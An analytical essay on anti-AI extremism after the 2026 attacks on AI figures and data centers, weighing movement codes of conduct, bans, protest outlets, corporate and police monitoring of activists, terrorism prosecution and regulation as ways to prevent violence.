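Scholars of extremism, unlike threat assessors, look beyond individuals to ask why technology provokes attacks. In *Stop the Machines*, an article about his book of the same name, Lubrano (2025) finds three recurring grievances in the history of resistance to machines. The first is material, such as the loss of a trade. The second, which he calls ontological, is a feeling that technology cuts people off from nature and each other. The third is existential, a fear that technology endangers humanity's survival.

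Lubrano traces the most violent current to the existential grievance. People in this current see modern technology as one system that nobody can reform, and they want to bring it down. They include some anarchists, some eco-fascists, and "eco-extremists" who want revenge on civilization. They usually act alone or in small cells.

Lubrano bases his argument on the history and beliefs of these movements, and he wrote the article almost a year before the attacks of April 2026. His argument fits people who hate industrial society better than it does those who fear one particular technology. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar distinction and describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern that don't necessarily lead to radicalization.

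Yannick Veilleux-Lepage applies some of the same ideas to AI in a framework that Abrams summarizes. He also identifies three areas of grievance: the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's personal and social lives. Two problems make all of them worse. The first, which he calls the accountability gap, is that when someone loses a job or a welfare payment because of an algorithm, so many people and companies had a part in the decision that nobody is clearly responsible. Angry people may then blame whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local politician. The second, the tempo problem, is that AI changes faster than laws and institutions can adapt, so lawful remedies seem unavailable.

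Veilleux-Lepage built this theory from historical comparisons and a few early cases, and he has not tested it on data. He accepts that such grievances can't be a sufficient cause, since hundreds of millions of people share them and almost none are violent. The accountability gap also doesn't explain the two attacks of April 2026 especially well. Ron Gibson had openly supported a particular data center, so his constituents knew whom to blame and could vote against him. Moreno-Gama apparently feared a future catastrophe, not an anonymous decision that had already hurt him. The tempo problem seems more useful here, because Moreno-Gama's posts and Kirchner's reported remarks both show impatience.

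### Rules inside the movement

PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. It described its other rules in a statement posted with WIRED's report on the 2025 threat to OpenAI. Organizers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site before a protest, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the sidewalk. Organizers also check signs and reject some, because even a picture of blood could look like a threat.

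A signed agreement gives a group clear grounds for expelling someone, and it may put off people who want a fight. Liaison with the police makes misunderstandings less likely. But no study has examined whether any of these rules prevents violence. No PauseAI US volunteer is known to have attacked anyone, but attacks are so rare that this proves little. Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the best-known attack, did not get as far as signing the agreement. Holly Elmore told Sharon Goldman that he had posted on a public server separate from her group's organizing channels and never got further in its onboarding process.

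The rules also limit lawful speech. A sign with blood on it is normally legal, and a protester may think it is the most honest way to depict extinction. The international organization went further and withdrew its endorsement of Elmore's group over attacks on people's character.

Money may have played a part in PauseAI's break with PauseAI US. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* claimed that SFF, a major funder, had refused to support PauseAI because the funder would not pay for advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence. The commenter said this included even jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. If this is true, donors can make activists more careful but also afraid to say ordinary things.

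PauseAI's advice to protest organizers includes having drinks together afterward and not directing anger at people nearby. PauseAI also claims there is no evidence of a backlash unless a protest is violent. Experiments on protests that block roads contradict this, though PauseAI's own protests don't block anything.

### Reporting a member

Because attackers often confide in people they know, other activists may be the first to hear of a plan. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* commits everyone at its protests to reporting threatening behavior immediately to organizers or the police. Its general *Code of Conduct* bans threats, including publishing someone's private information, in all the group's spaces.

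PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* requires moderators to pass concerns to a designated person, who decides whether to tell the police. Members don't need to be certain that something is wrong to report a concern. They should write down what they saw, using the other person's own words, and not investigate. Responses range from an informal talk to a permanent ban and a referral to the authorities, and the person may be suspended while the designated person looks into the case. Nobody may punish a member for a mistaken report made in good faith.

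This is close to what threat assessors would want, but the protocol seems designed mainly to protect members from each other, and much of it covers children and harassment. It lists distress and sudden changes in behavior as warning signs, but gives no specific advice about a member who might attack an outsider. Members worried about a senior leader are supposed to contact an external adviser, whose name was still "to be confirmed" in the published version. That could matter, because the Stop AI member who caused the most alarm was one of its founders.

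The attack on Sam Altman's home also showed that routine moderation could destroy evidence. When PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama, a moderator began deleting his messages, as was normal for a banned user. Others stopped the moderator once they realized that investigators might need the messages. Fortune reported that Discord, which hosts PauseAI's server, also banned Moreno-Gama, but only after his arrest.

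Reporting can harm innocent people. Police may visit someone in distress over a bad joke, and members who expect to be reported may stop confiding in anyone. Some activists also distrust the police for good reason. Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Agreement* tells members to protect each other's identities around the authorities and not to talk to the police unless trained to do so. These rules make sense for a group whose members get arrested for sitting in roads, but they might make an untrained member who hears something frightening hesitate to call the police.

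### Whether strict rules push people out of reach

One objection to banning people is that the angriest ones go somewhere nobody is watching. Moreno-Gama may be an example. He stopped posting on Stop AI's forum several months before the attack, after asking whether talk of violence would get him banned. If someone had asked why he wanted to know, they might have learned something, or he might have left anyway.

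Some evidence on bans comes from other online communities. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels," men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters who moved used more hostile language than before. Bans may therefore protect the many people who might otherwise join, while making a few members more hostile. The study measured what people wrote, not whether they hurt anyone.

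A group could ban someone who talks of violence from its forum while one experienced person stays in touch with them. Tolerating such talk would be a poor solution, since other frightened people would read it. PauseAI's protocol provides follow-up for people affected by a safeguarding concern, but has no step for checking on someone who has been banned. Volunteers can't provide psychiatric care, and staying in touch with someone who has threatened others may be dangerous, so a mental health team may be better suited to the job.

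### Protest as an outlet

Many activists believe that lawful protest makes violence less likely by giving frightened people something to do. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* acknowledges that some people have lost faith in democracy, and responds to their despair by saying that a pause is achievable. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the largest protest by the group's British branch had once drawn fewer than 50 people, but within a year the branch had helped organize the march through King's Cross and collected the signatures of 63 politicians on an open letter.

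The hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025 was a more extreme outlet. In his announcement, which a forum reposted as *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Michaël Trazzi called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race toward more powerful AI. Two days later Denys Sheremet, who also had a background in AI, came from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi told Dazed that even walking up stairs tired him, but that he felt "energised by the support."

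That remark fits the theory that people feel less desperate when others join them. But Trazzi gave no sign of wanting to hurt anyone, so the hunger strike can't have diverted him from violence. The strike also put his health at risk, which makes it a dangerous outlet to recommend to a person in crisis.

If Nirit Weiss-Blatt is right that warnings of extinction radicalize vulnerable people, a bigger protest could do harm by exposing more of them to the message. Each theory could be true of different people. Testing them would require following newcomers for years and comparing those who joined a group with similar people who didn't, which nobody appears to have done.

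### Guards, badges and watching activists

Guards and locked doors work without anyone having to predict who is dangerous. Security staff met the man who attacked OpenAI's headquarters in April 2026, and police arrested him there before he could set the building on fire. Telling employees to hide their badges and logos, as OpenAI did in 2025, makes them harder for strangers to identify on the street. These measures put little burden on lawful protesters, provided guards leave them alone on public sidewalks. But they can shift the danger to executives' homes, which are harder to protect than offices, or to people such as city councilmen, who usually have no guards.

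Guards also face much of the risk, as the one at Altman's house did on the night of the attack. In 2026, guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorized a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home.

Companies also try to spot trouble earlier. In September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists. He cited a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist whose duties included investigating "activism," listed alongside terrorism and crime. He also found a podcast in which Anthropic's security managers discussed Samdesk, a service that alerts clients to risks. Samdesk had given them about an hour's warning that a protest near a traveling executive would start early, and they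 took the executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Anthropic's approach is roughly what threat assessors recommend, though Boguslaw's term for it, "pre-crime," makes it sound stranger than it is. The company had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior" over time to catch escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company later reported to police. This suggests that the tracking finds some of the right people, but nobody can say how accurate it is without knowing how many others the company tracks.

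Listing activism as a threat is harder to defend. The evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests and tracks individuals it is worried about, but not that it keeps files on peaceful protesters. The company could settle much of the doubt by publishing its rules for adding people to its list and removing them. Without published rules, someone who works for a public agency or a rival lab might reasonably stay away from a lawful march. The journalist Brian Merchant mocked the company for using surveillance to help its executives avoid the public.

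Another case shows how hard these decisions are. Anthropic told police that a user had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights." The company cited its own policy and withheld the messages, so officers could not judge for themselves how serious he was. He told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company because it could be liable if it kept quiet and someone died. But Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* also quotes his warning that the more people hate AI companies, the greater the pressure to report harmless users.

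### Meeting critics and changing the message

Lubrano advises companies and officials to engage with opponents of AI rather than dismiss them as technophobes. He says the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. A meeting could show activists that lawful pressure gets a response, and it might correct mistaken ideas on both sides. It would not make dissent harder. The companies have done little of this. For example, Anthropic never answered Guido Reichstadter's request for a meeting during his hunger strike.

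A company might fear that meeting a hunger striker would encourage others to starve themselves. It could avoid that by holding regular meetings that anyone can ask to attend without doing something dangerous. There seem to be no published accounts of a frontier AI company doing this with its opponents, so its effect on anger or threats is unknown. A meeting that changes nothing could also leave people more cynical.

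Better publicity might win over people who see no benefit in AI, but it is unlikely to reassure someone who expects AI to kill them or whose well is running dry. Some people think the industry mainly needs to explain itself better. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, argues that most people know AI can help them write emails but not that scientists use it to look for new drugs and diagnose rare diseases. She concedes that no AI-created drug had yet reached the market.

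Amodei has described the industry's unpopularity as "fundamentally a crisis of trust," and in a survey for Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust a company probably won't believe its advertisements, so binding commitments and outside inspection seem more likely to help than more advertising.

### Police monitoring of data center opponents

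The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center in Philadelphia, a fusion center where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, issued a bulletin about threats to data centers on December 4, 2025, four months before the shooting at Gibson's house. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) published the document the following June.

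The analysts had found anonymous posts about burning down or sabotaging data centers, a meme, and a blog post that borrowed its title from the science fiction novel *Dune*. They had "medium confidence" that extremists might attack data centers in the region, but no specific information about any plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) adds that the analysts relied on news stories, a journal article and Department of Homeland Security reports.

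In principle, monitoring public posts can catch leakage, and someone who names a building and a date for an attack warrants a police visit. But the bulletin also listed calls for protests and boycotts, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills," as indicators of a growing threat. Most Americans oppose a data center near their home, so complaints about electricity prices do little to distinguish an attacker from anyone else.

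A police spokesman, Eric Gripp, replied that such assessments cover publicly available information and aim to give agencies "situational awareness," not to treat lawful speech as a crime. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, feared the assessments would discourage people from discussing what data centers do to their communities. A resident who learns that police analysts study complaints about bills might well decide not to speak at a zoning meeting, though nobody seems to have measured how many people have done so.

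Earlier cases support Hetznecker's concern. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups including fracking opponents. In 2019, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, Virginia's fusion center compared pipeline protesters' threat of a boycott to bombings by foreign terrorist groups.

The Philadelphia bulletin is part of a wider monitoring effort. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of reports from fusion centers, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. A Gizmodo article on official fears that the AI backlash could turn into violent extremism warns that the threat of terrorism could give an administration friendly to AI a convenient reason to watch its critics. The published excerpts don't show that this monitoring has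 stopped an attack, though police may have reasons to keep a success secret.

Lubrano recommends proportionate policing and warns that treating a fringe movement as a major security threat can confirm its followers' beliefs. For example, if police kept a file on people who complain about their bills, someone who already thinks the government serves the technology companies would see it as evidence for that view.

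### Prosecution as domestic terrorism

Calling an attack domestic terrorism can bring more investigators and a longer sentence, which might deter others and would keep a dangerous person in prison. Federal prosecutors have said they may treat the attack on Altman's home this way. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Moreno-Gama already faces up to 20 years on one federal charge, and a person in acute psychosis may not consider the sentence.

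Ordinary criminal law can also deal with organized intimidation. Leaders of the British campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences went to prison for conspiracy to blackmail. Those convictions punished particular acts, whereas a terrorism label can spread to people who share only the attacker's opinions. The federal government has already moved in that direction, and WIRED links the recent surveillance to a presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, that directs the Justice Department's attention to people with "anti-American" views. There is no evidence yet on how the label affects violence over AI, since none of the known attacks has led to a reported conviction.

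### Responsive regulation

In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams argues that police should focus narrowly on signs of violent intent while politicians respond to the public's complaints. She says people are more likely to consider violence when neither companies nor the government listens to them. Only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time in 2025, and 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. She thinks temporary bans on data centers could relieve some of the pressure.

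This proposal burdens lawful dissent less than any form of monitoring, and it has other benefits even if it prevents no attacks. But the evidence that it lowers the danger is thin. Abrams relies on a few cases to argue that anti-tech violence is accelerating, including an alleged plot to attack a UFC fight at the White House with drones. That plot is connected to AI through one suspect, who had reportedly been in touch with a group whose many grievances included data centers' use of water. Low trust in government is also a poor predictor of violence, because most of the country shares it.

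Developers object that a moratorium would reduce jobs and tax revenue. Others may worry that it would reward whoever shot at a councilman's door, but Veilleux-Lepage argued in an interview with Combs that regulation is not a concession to extremists. Most people asking for it are peaceful, and refusing them because of one gunman would let him block what they want.

To test whether moratoriums reduce threats, researchers could compare places where one narrowly passed in November 2026 with places where one narrowly failed, counting the threats against local officials in each over the following years. This would be a fairer test than comparing all towns with and without moratoriums, which would not settle the question because towns pass them where people are already angry. So few threats are recorded that even a real difference might take a long time to appear.
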